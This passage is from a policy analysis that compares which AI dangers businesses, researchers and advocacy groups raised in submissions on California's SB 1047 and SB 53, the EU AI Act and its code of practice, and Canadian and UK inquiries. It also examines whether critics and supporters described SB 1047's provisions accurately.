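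The other argument concerned China. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and that this made 2024 the worst time for new burdens. The firm feared that developers would move to other states or countries, including China. It added that the US government already considered China a "country of concern" that might exploit AI to undermine American security. Unlike OpenAI in its letter, the firm described an actor who intends harm, but it did not say how China would use the technology or how much damage it would do. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* likewise warned that the bill could undermine American leadership in AI.

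On weapons and cyberattacks, Andreessen Horowitz argued that California would gain almost nothing from the bill because existing laws already punish people who make bioweapons or carry out large attacks. That could be true even if AI helps such people. The argument also leaves out part of the bill's purpose. Supporters wanted developers to make attacks harder to carry out, while criminal penalties can be imposed only after an attack, if the police find the attacker.

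### Researchers on both sides

Ion Stoica, a UC Berkeley professor and Databricks co-founder who later signed the open letter against the bill, testified at the July hearing that California would be regulating "some hypothetical risks" with tests that were also hypothetical. He did not rule out the risks, and proposed that the state fund research into them, let researchers publish benchmarks, and require testing later if companies refused to do it.

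Stoica was more definite about China. He thought the bill would discourage Californians from building open models, and that everyone would soon use foreign ones instead. Three of the top six open models in his group's public ranking were already Chinese. He also expected researchers to leave for China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. He told the committee that the world would become more dangerous as a result, but he traced the effects only as far as a change in market share and did not say who would be hurt when an American company used a Chinese model.

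Dan Hendrycks, who testified for the bill, had helped create a test of whether models have knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. He could presumably have described a biological threat model in detail, but in his two minutes he listed his research and asked for safeguards against AI's "most severe risks". When a member asked about relying on voluntary commitments, he replied that companies had disbanded or lost safety teams, and that lawmakers had waited too long to act on social media.

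In the committee's 2024 analysis, the views of other worried academics come mainly from statements they had signed in 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not describe who or what would cause extinction, or how. Academics disagreed even within Berkeley, where Stoica's colleague Stuart Russell had signed a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That letter raised the dangers of propaganda, job losses and "loss of control of our civilization".

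### Sponsors, unions and civil rights groups

The sponsors of SB 1047 described the dangers mostly in general terms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that "the nation's security could be seriously harmed", and Encode Justice referred to national security and public safety. At the hearing, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice asked for tests for "catastrophic hazards" but spent more time on the damage social media had done. The bill's definition of critical harm already specified the weapons, the attacks and the minimum damage, so the sponsors may have seen no need to repeat those details.

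Supporters of SB 53 described more specific dangers. A letter from the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and a coalition of technology equity groups listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The list came from the report of Newsom's expert working group, which had called the evidence for these risks "unclear but growing". The coalition signed the letter even though equity groups usually campaign on other problems, such as unfair decisions about jobs and housing.

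The unions' reasons are much harder to find. SEIU California, part of a large service workers' union, supported both bills, and a regional council of ironworkers supported SB 53. SEIU's representative at the 2024 hearing gave only his name, organisation and position. TechEquity's representative did the same, but committee staff had reprinted the group's general principles on AI. The principles, which don't cover catastrophes, are that people should have a say in technology that controls their access to work, housing and healthcare, and that governments must deal with "concentrated power".

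The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy would have supported SB 1047 if lawmakers had amended it, and Oakland Privacy supported SB 53 outright. Neither the printed lists nor these positions show whether a group feared bioweapons or simply wanted more control over technology companies.

### Lofgren and the harms people already face

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter of 7 August 2024 that California's SB 1047 was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted these with misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

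In these threat models, harm takes fewer steps. A particular person suffers immediately when someone uses an AI tool to make a fake sexual image of them, or when an employer's software unfairly rejects their job application. Each case is far smaller than a critical harm, but there can be a great many, and Lofgren did not estimate the number.

In August 2024, she judged that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models lead to mass casualties or harmful weapons, citing research on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. She allowed that the dangers of releasing very capable models might justify the bill's precautions, but thought the evidence suggested otherwise. A federal report in July 2024 had recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

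Twelve days later, in their letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They used this point to cast doubt on the available tests. But an unsolved safety problem is also a reason to worry, so the statement fits badly with the idea that the dangers were merely hypothetical.

Lofgren also shared some of the investors' fears. She wrote that small companies had access to advanced models only because bigger companies released them, and that the bill would harm American competitiveness, though she did not mention China. Wiener told the July hearing that other bills before the Legislature dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, so the absence of these present harms from SB 1047 is poor evidence that he thought them unimportant.

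### The same themes in the US Senate

The argument about China was already familiar in Washington when Wiener introduced SB 1047. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages into themes and found that industry witnesses and senators shared the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the national interest. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

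That theme closely resembles the China argument in the 2024 letters. William Dally, a senior vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. The belief that AI is inevitable strengthens such arguments, because if nobody can stop the technology, a law can only affect who builds it. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and did not expect a pause, although some experts had asked for one.

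Leach argues that industry spread these ideas, and that the ideas pushed aside current harms such as automated scams against older people. The quotations are good evidence that both industry and senators held the ideas, but weaker evidence of where the senators got them. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, before Dally used the same image at the third. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, but one of Leach's main industry examples, a warning against China's approach to regulation, comes from the fifth.

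Leach's figures for the witnesses don't match either. Leach lists 21 people testifying in the description of the method, but the results put industry at ten of sixteen participants. Ten of 21 would be slightly under half, not the overwhelming majority that the abstract suggests. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so senators gave some time to present harms. Because Leach was looking for shared assumptions, he didn't count how often witnesses described a disaster. One witness, Sam Altman of OpenAI, told the senators he was afraid that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

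### Why a missing danger is weak evidence

Anthropic warned of destructive autonomous systems in July 2024 but did not mention them in August. The company is very unlikely to have stopped worrying about them in four weeks. The August letter was about whether Newsom should sign a particular bill, and misuse was enough to make the case. Committee staff also choose which passages to reprint. In 2025 the California Chamber's coalition described its point about small models as consistent with its position on SB 1047, but that point is not in the passages staff reprinted in June 2024.

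Opponents have another reason to leave dangers out, because describing a biological attack reminds lawmakers why somebody proposed the bill. Time limits also restrict what speakers can say. At the July hearing, the representatives of SEIU, TechEquity, TechNet and Andreessen Horowitz could give only a name and a position on the bill, and the chair stopped Stoica as he was asking to make one more point.

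Few writers denied a danger outright. Chamber of Progress came closest in March 2024, while Lofgren and Stoica mostly argued that nobody had yet shown the danger to be real. In the table, "accepted" means the writer treated the danger as real, and "remote" means the writer considered it hypothetical or unproven. A dash means only that the danger is missing from the documents and testimony discussed above.

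| Group | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Present harms | Concentration | Loss of ground to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | accepted: Anthropic, July | accepted: Anthropic, July | accepted: Anthropic, July | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | accepted: OpenAI | – | – | accepted: OpenAI | – | accepted: OpenAI |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | accepted: Washington Examiner | – |
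| California Chamber, with TechNet in 2025 | – | accepted, but not as new: Assembly committee, 2025 | – | – | accepted: CalMatters | – |
| U.S. Chamber | – | – | – | – | accepted: U.S. Chamber of Commerce | – |
| Chamber of Progress | – | – | denied in its March 2024 letter; remote: Assembly committee, 2025 | – | accepted: Assembly committee, 2024 | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | accepted, as already illegal: Andreessen Horowitz | accepted, as already illegal: Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | accepted: Andreessen Horowitz | accepted: Andreessen Horowitz |
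| Engine | – | – | – | – | accepted: Engine | – |
| Y Combinator founders | – | – | – | – | accepted: Mozilla | – |
| Ion Stoica | remote: CalMatters | remote: CalMatters | remote: CalMatters | – | – | accepted: CalMatters |
| Sponsors of SB 1047 | accepted: CalMatters | – | – | – | accepted: Assembly committee, 2024 | – |
| Secure AI Project and equity groups | accepted: Assembly committee, 2025 | accepted: Assembly committee, 2025 | accepted: Assembly committee, 2025 | – | – | – |
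| TechEquity, general principles | – | – | – | accepted: Assembly committee, 2024 | accepted: Assembly committee, 2024 | – |
| SEIU California and ironworkers | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zoe Lofgren | remote: House Science Committee Democrats | – | remote, as "existential risks": House Science Committee Democrats | accepted: House Science Committee Democrats | accepted: House Science Committee Democrats | accepted, without naming China: House Science Committee Democrats |

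## Which dangers did submissions in the European Union and other countries describe?

In the first three years of the European debate, submitters wrote mainly about discrimination, surveillance, unsafe products and the danger of falling behind other countries. Weapons and loss of control became central only when the EU had to decide what to do about the largest models. Even then, many groups thought the official list of dangers left out important ones.

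### The 2020 White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for an AI law, and the public could comment from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The Commission's questionnaire asked respondents to rate six concerns from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"):

- AI may endanger safety;
- AI may breach fundamental rights;
- AI may lead to discriminatory outcomes;
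- AI may take actions that nobody can explain;
- AI may make it harder for people who suffer harm to get compensation;
- AI is not always accurate.

About 90% of participants in the European Commission's consultation feared breaches of fundamental rights, according to Wahl's short account of the results, *Commission*. The Commission had suggested this concern to them in a list that did not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

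Respondents could add other concerns in a text box. EDRi's *AI Consultation Response* (2020), from a network of European digital rights groups, gave five of the six concerns the top score and accuracy a 4. It added the use of AI in public services "without democratic oversight, transparency or sufficient evidence to justify the need", and the spread of opaque, privately owned technology. PICUM, a Brussels group that works with undocumented migrants, complained of AI in sensitive areas "without adequate democratic oversight, transparency or evidence to justify the need". The two groups evidently worked from a shared text, so a coder should not count them as independent reports of the same concern. PICUM also named policing and immigration control, which were closer to its own work.

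Many business submissions were about lost opportunities. The French aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation focused "more on concerns than on opportunities". The German AI initiative appliedAI warned in its *Response to the 2020 European Commission’s White Paper on AI* (2020) that European companies could lose "competitive power even as they uphold theoretical principles". Submissions treated product safety largely as a question of who pays when something goes wrong. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, wrote that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". A trade union body wanted a ban on AI in safety-critical systems unless people could explain the AI's decisions.

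Some rights got little attention. *What rights matter*, a study of the same submissions, found that social rights were marginal in the debate.

### What non-state actors wanted

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used the questionnaire to compare businesses with other groups. From 1,216 contributions, they removed 460 without a named organisation, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. They averaged each respondent's answers on the six concerns and, separately, on six questions about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and the quality of training data. The table gives the averages their statistical model predicts.

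| Group | Number in sample | Concern about AI (1 to 5) | Support for strict rules (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. But their averages were still around 4 out of 5. This suggests that most of the businesses that answered agreed that AI raised serious concerns and that the EU should impose some binding requirements.

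Technology companies and their associations scored about 0.4 lower on concern than other businesses, though the difference could be due to chance. The two groups gave similar answers about how strict the law should be. Businesses in countries with strong commercial AI sectors were also less concerned. The predicted score fell from about 4.1 in the country with the weakest sector to 3.8 in the one with the strongest, while the gap between businesses and other groups widened. Tallberg and colleagues had expected this, because companies in those countries have more to gain from AI and campaigners there have seen more of its problems.

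The scores cover only the six listed concerns, so they can't be used to tell who worried about catastrophic misuse in 2020. Most non-business groups scored so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly separate the fairly worried from the very worried. The "others" category also includes public authorities, although the study is about non-state actors. The gap between business and non-business groups might look different in the written comments, since Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that business associations stressed such concerns more in their texts than in their ratings.

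### The 2021 proposal regulated uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and took feedback on it that summer. The proposal put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, exam marking, policing and safety components in products. Much like EU law on lifts or medical devices, it required checks before a product goes on sale.

Most of the argument was therefore about which uses to ban or call high-risk. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a general ban on recognising people by their faces or other features in public places. Later that year, more than 100 civil society organisations called for bans on predictive policing and some other uses. The Future of Life Institute, which later supported SB 1047, asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems, which did not fit a law organised by use. As Tallberg and colleagues note, consultations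 after 2020 drew fewer submissions and focused on specific proposals, so nobody has comparable scores for this stage.

### OpenAI's paper and the fight over foundation models

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft law. The paper became public only because Time magazine obtained it through a freedom of information request (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

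OpenAI wanted to keep its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", it wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, and argued that labeling AI-generated content would be enough. It also asked for exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check.

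The dangers under discussion were deception and unfair decisions about people's jobs, far milder than the harm to the world that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised in the US Senate eight months later. OpenAI had described its safeguards at length, but did not want the law to treat its models as high-risk by default. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who read OpenAI's paper for Time, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". The amendment was missing from the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for", but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI's paper made.

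The Parliament's text created separate duties for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. On 30 June 2023 over 150 executives objected in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the three founders of the French developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun of Meta. They warned of "a critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic". Shin (2023) reported the warning in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*.

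The executives argued that dependence would cause harm because countries with the most powerful language models would gain a decisive advantage over their competitors. They expected these models to replace search engines and become everyday assistants, which would let their owners influence European culture as well as the economy. The letter is vaguer about harm from AI itself, and the executives wrote that "we know very little about the real risks". But they also wrote that the law must enforce safety testing before new models are released, a requirement that several opponents of SB 1047 would have found hard to accept a year later.

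That November the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued against rules for foundation models in a joint paper quoted by TechInformed, saying that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct. There would be no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules. A group of AI experts replied in a letter to the German government that an AI Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure".

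The three governments argued, much as Chamber of Progress and other opponents of SB 1047 did, that lawmakers should regulate misuse rather than the models themselves. Negotiators in Brussels rejected this argument in December 2023, when they agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

### Which dangers belong on the code's list?

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and companies, academics and campaigners commented on successive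 drafts. The code is the closest European equivalent of the American bills because it concerns the same few developers and mostly the same models.

The drafters started with six risks, and their list got shorter.

| Danger | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | required | required | required | required |
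| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | required | required | required | required |
| Loss of control | required | required, as "loss of human oversight" | required | required |
| AI that automates AI research | required | part of loss of oversight | part of loss of control | part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | required, with disinformation | required, if large-scale and harmful | required, if harmful | required, if harmful |
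| Illegal discrimination | required | required | optional | among the risks to consider |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | open question | among the risks to consider | optional | among the risks to consider |

The first draft, which the European Commission published, described manipulation broadly, including loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published a month later, dropped those examples and explained how the drafters chose risks. They looked for harm that would spread quickly, set off further harm or be impossible to reverse, and for cases in which a few people could do great damage. They also considered whether international reports recognised the risk and whether a developer could test for it. A biological attack fits these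 criteria better than unfair treatment of job applicants, which usually builds up through many small decisions, but the second draft still listed discrimination.

The third draft moved it to an appendix of optional risks. Developers had to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess one fully only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Objections came quickly, the most detailed from CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

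The drafters had argued that other laws were better suited to protecting rights. CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps. For example, the risk rules of the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems apply to whoever builds the finished product. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's biased model must reduce the risks it can reasonably address through the tool's design, but it may be unable to fix the model.

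The drafters also thought that a systemic risk had to result from a model's advanced capabilities. CDT called this too narrow, because a mediocre model used by hundreds of millions of people can spread bias widely, and the Act's introductory notes mention bias and discrimination as risks of these models. It also pointed to research in which larger models processed African American English better but produced output more prejudiced against its speakers, which would make some discrimination a result of greater capability. The drafters had a reasonable case based on the Act's wording, since its definition includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Their case was weaker on what lawmakers had meant, since members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to complain about the change.

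Later that month a coalition published CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the children's charity 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, the European Writers' Council and The Future Society, which works on the governance of advanced AI. They asked the Commission to include sexual abuse images and risks to fundamental rights in the required list. They did not ask it to remove loss of control or weapons. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) made a similar complaint in its published comments, and wanted developers to assess threats to democracy as well as risks to rights.

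The drafters had also argued that companies could comply more easily if the code matched their existing safety frameworks. The coalition objected that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to address human rights and child abuse material in any meaningful way. If the drafters partly followed those frameworks, the overlap between the code's list and the dangers American developers describe isn't independent confirmation that these are the right dangers.

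In its paper *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, by contrast, complained about "the definition of risks outside of an established scientific consensus" and wanted developers to share their test results so that others could study such risks. Ion Stoica similarly objected that SB 1047 would have the state use unproven tests to regulate hypothetical dangers.

The final code kept the third draft's four required risks and partly addressed the coalition's concerns. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory must list possible risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. Examples include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. A developer must therefore consider discrimination but can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Three of the four required risks correspond roughly to dangers in SB 1047 and SB 53, while the fourth,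 large-scale manipulation, has no equivalent in either California bill.

### Who signed, and why others refused

Several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Most of them later signed the final code. By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers had.

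Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty, went well beyond the AI Act, and would hold back frontier models in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said the rest would harm innovation and called the copyright chapter overreach. Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of it could slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

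None of these companies justified its decision by saying that a listed danger was imaginary, but that doesn't show they all believed in the dangers. A company might sign whatever it thought about bioweapons, because signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with a law that applies anyway. xAI's choice is a little more informative, because it accepted only the chapter on catastrophic risks and turned down the other two. But xAI had already published a draft safety framework, which may have made that chapter easier to accept.

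### Delay, and dependence on American technology

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on important parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were damaging Europe's ability to compete. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk uses. More than 120 civil society groups and unions opposed the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law, which they saw as an attack on fundamental rights.

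The proposal did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the delay campaign was more about hiring software and credit scoring than bioweapons. The two sides had returned to roughly the dangers they described in 2020.

European companies also cited dependence on foreign suppliers when asking for more government intervention. Nover's *Europe's biggest companies want to "Buy European"* describes a letter that over 90 companies, including Airbus and Dassault Systèmes, sent to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in March 2025. The companies wanted "radical action" and warned that Europe's reliance on foreign technology would be nearly complete in less than three years. That deadline, early 2028, has not yet passed, and "nearly complete" would be hard to measure. Leaders of Airbus and Dassault Systèmes had also signed the 2023 letter for lighter regulation. Companies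 can cite dependence in support of either demand, so a coder can't infer an organisation's position on an AI law from a mention of dependence.

American opponents of SB 1047 made a similar argument about national advantage, with China as the rival. The European executives feared losing to the United States, while companies there told lawmakers that their lead was in danger.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

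Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill, and a House of Commons committee published the briefs it received. The proposed act defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual, and dealt separately with biased decisions. Critics argued that this ignored harm to groups and society. They also objected that the act exempted government institutions, including the police and security services, whose use of AI worried them most.

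The hearings still covered larger dangers, despite the definition. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who later supported SB 1047, told the committee in February 2024 that Canada needed a law quickly. He warned that people could misuse very capable systems or lose control of them. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into large language models in 2023. The inquiry was not about a bill, and it asked an open question about the greatest opportunities and risks over the next three years. The answers filled more than 900 pages and described dangers ranging from cyberattacks and disinformation to the market power of a few companies. Copyright became one of the main disputes. Publishers and other rights holders complained that developers had used their work without permission, while OpenAI replied that nobody could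 train the leading models of the time without copyrighted material. The committee reported in February 2024 that a catastrophe causing thousands of British deaths was unlikely within three years, though it did not rule one out.

### Does the wording of the question explain the difference?

What lawmakers ask about clearly affects which dangers a submission describes. The EU's draft law covered hiring and education, and OpenAI wrote to the EU about job descriptions and exam questions. The House of Lords was interested in training data, and OpenAI wrote to it about copyright, among other things. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, and OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's models also improved a great deal between 2022 and 2024, which gave it more reason to discuss weapons, but the company probably still cared about copyright when it wrote to Wiener.

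California's SB 1047 covered only critical harms, so its supporters had little reason to discuss facial recognition or unfair hiring. The California letters may therefore exaggerate how much Americans worried about weapons compared with other dangers, just as the Commission's questionnaire may exaggerate how much Europeans worried about rights.

Timing also partly explains this. When the White Paper consultation closed in June 2020, OpenAI had only just announced GPT-3. Few organisations would have written about AI that helps to make pathogens even if the Commission had asked.

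The drafting of the code allows a fairer comparison, because it concerned the same kind of model as SB 1047 and took place only months later. The first draft listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its drafters asked which risks they should add. European civil society groups still fought hardest over discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images, whereas Encode Justice and the other sponsors of SB 1047 had concentrated on catastrophes. Some of that difference comes from who took part, since rights organisations had worked on the AI Act for years and the sponsors of SB 1047 had chosen its subject themselves. But the European groups knew that they were commenting on frontier models and could see weapons on the list, so the wording of the question can't fully explain the difference.

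## Did the submissions describe the bills correctly?

The submissions often described the bills incorrectly, and both sides made mistakes. Opponents of SB 1047 exaggerated how much proof it demanded and who could go to prison, but they also found real faults, and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, fixed several of them. Supporters mostly erred by leaving out duties or describing wording that was not yet in the bill.

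Whether a claim about the bill was correct depends on when it was made. According to LegiScan, lawmakers amended the bill several times in the spring of 2024, then again on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The table compares the California Legislature's April text with three later versions. The 20 June column follows the draft printed two days earlier in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

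| | 16 April | 5 June | 20 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging a model safe | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care" |
| Lying in a certificate | perjury | perjury | perjury | no new crime |
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | those held by "a person" | those held by the first developer or a cluster operator, except under open licences | "a covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | only those the developer controls |
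| Fine-tuning that makes the modifier responsible | no amount | over 25% of the original computation | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing over $10 million |
| Newly trained models covered | over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million | same as 5 June | same as 5 June |
| Federal guidance | must implement | must implement | must consider | must consider |

### Did developers have to prove that a model was safe?

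The R Street Institute coalition wrote that the bill's "limited duty exemption" would require developers to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The exemption was for models whose developers could rule out dangerous abilities before training. It was optional, so no developer had to meet its test.

The coalition's claim about a "guarantee" is harder to judge, but it is partly accurate for the April text and not for the text after 5 June. In April, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, even after outside experts had modified it. That is only slightly less than a guarantee. On 5 June, Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance", which the amended bill defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

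Some critics kept describing the older standard, or a stricter one that the bill never had. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a letter from Caltech researchers who called the necessary degree of confidence "virtually impossible", though the bill by then required only reasonable assurance. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the standard correctly that July, so a careful reader could have done the same.

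The California Chamber of Commerce made a stronger claim in June, which the 5 June text does not support. The Chamber argued that developers had to test a model before they could train it, and that this "perpetual catch-22" prevented them from training frontier models altogether. But the text let developers train under safeguards and apply for the exemption afterwards. Committee staff did agree that the exemption put developers in an impossible position, and it was odd to ask for a finding about a model that did not exist yet. Staff abolished the exemption, which left developers with more duties than before.

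### Could a mistake send a developer to prison?

Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so the provision did not support the claim, promoted by Y Combinator, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

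Other opponents were more accurate. In a podcast summary, Andreessen Horowitz warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury, which was true if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In its August letter, the firm conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but pointed out that officers would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as the size of the harms a model might cause. It feared that an officer who left out some unlikely disaster could be charged. This would not have been perjury if the officer honestly thought the disaster too remote to mention, though fear of an ambitious prosecutor might still have made people cautious. Brookings notes that perjury convictions are rare because intent is so hard to prove.

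### The kill switch

Opponents had a better case on the shutdown duty. In April, the bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer in the possession of "a person". The drafters did not say which person. If it meant anyone, developers of open-weight models could not comply, because they cannot stop copies on other people's computers.

On 5 June Wiener limited the duty to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. He also added an exception for models under open licences, which MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes as an answer to open-source developers. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was too hard to interpret. The complaint was reasonable, since the clause excluded models under a licence "that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis".

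The committee rewrote the definition, and staff announced that developers would need a switch only for models they controlled. "The open source community can rest easy," they wrote. But in the draft attached to that analysis, the restriction to models under the developer's control applied only to "covered model derivatives" and not to "a covered model", which the list gave separately. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary repeated the list with the same gap. The wording did not settle the question, though a court could well have agreed with the staff, since the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative.

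The bill had this wording when Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher, published her warning that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings treats her claim as ambiguous, which seems right, and the text partly supports it. But Brookings overstates the contrast when it adds that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control, because the April text had not. The final amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the disputed item.

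### Who answers for a modified model?

Critics who complained in May about the bill's treatment of modified models were right. Brookings concedes this one real problem in the 16 May version, which let a developer "alter another’s model indefinitely without transferring liability", and the problem was already there in April. Any modified copy counted as a derivative, however much work went into it, and only a model trained entirely independently was exempt. The original developer's safety plan had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable a derivative with a hazardous capability. If a company released a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and someone else used twice as much compute modifying it, the company still had to plan for the result, while the person who modified it escaped most of the duties.

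The 5 June text made the modifier responsible once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example. The committee then set a fixed figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its own staff doubted that this was workable. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) for GPT-4's training, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, a modifier could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as the original training used. The first developer would remain responsible for any such changes until fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the original computation. "It is not clear that this is possible," staff wrote, before asking for a way to update the number later.

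The August amendments added a $10 million cost threshold to the test. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a list from one of the bill's sponsors, presents this as protection for people who fine-tune models. But the drafters put the same threshold into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the California Legislature's final text no longer counted a copy as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it for less than $10 million. The original developer might then have had no specific duty about the cheap modifications that worried the staff, though a court might have treated this as a drafting slip.

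### What supporters left out

Brookings wrote that only developers who train very large and costly models would have "compliance responsibilities". The final text also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who buy enough computation to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down those customers' models. It set rules for auditors and barred contractors from silencing whistleblowers. Brookings mentioned the customer checks elsewhere, but described them as a rule for exports of cloud computing, a limit that is not in the bill. The cluster duties would not have applied to a small hosting company, because a cluster had to be capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ each.

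Brookings also describes the bill as largely clarifying the reasonable care that developers already owe under ordinary negligence law. But Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill contained new obligations, because negligence law does not require a company to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year or report incidents within 72 hours.

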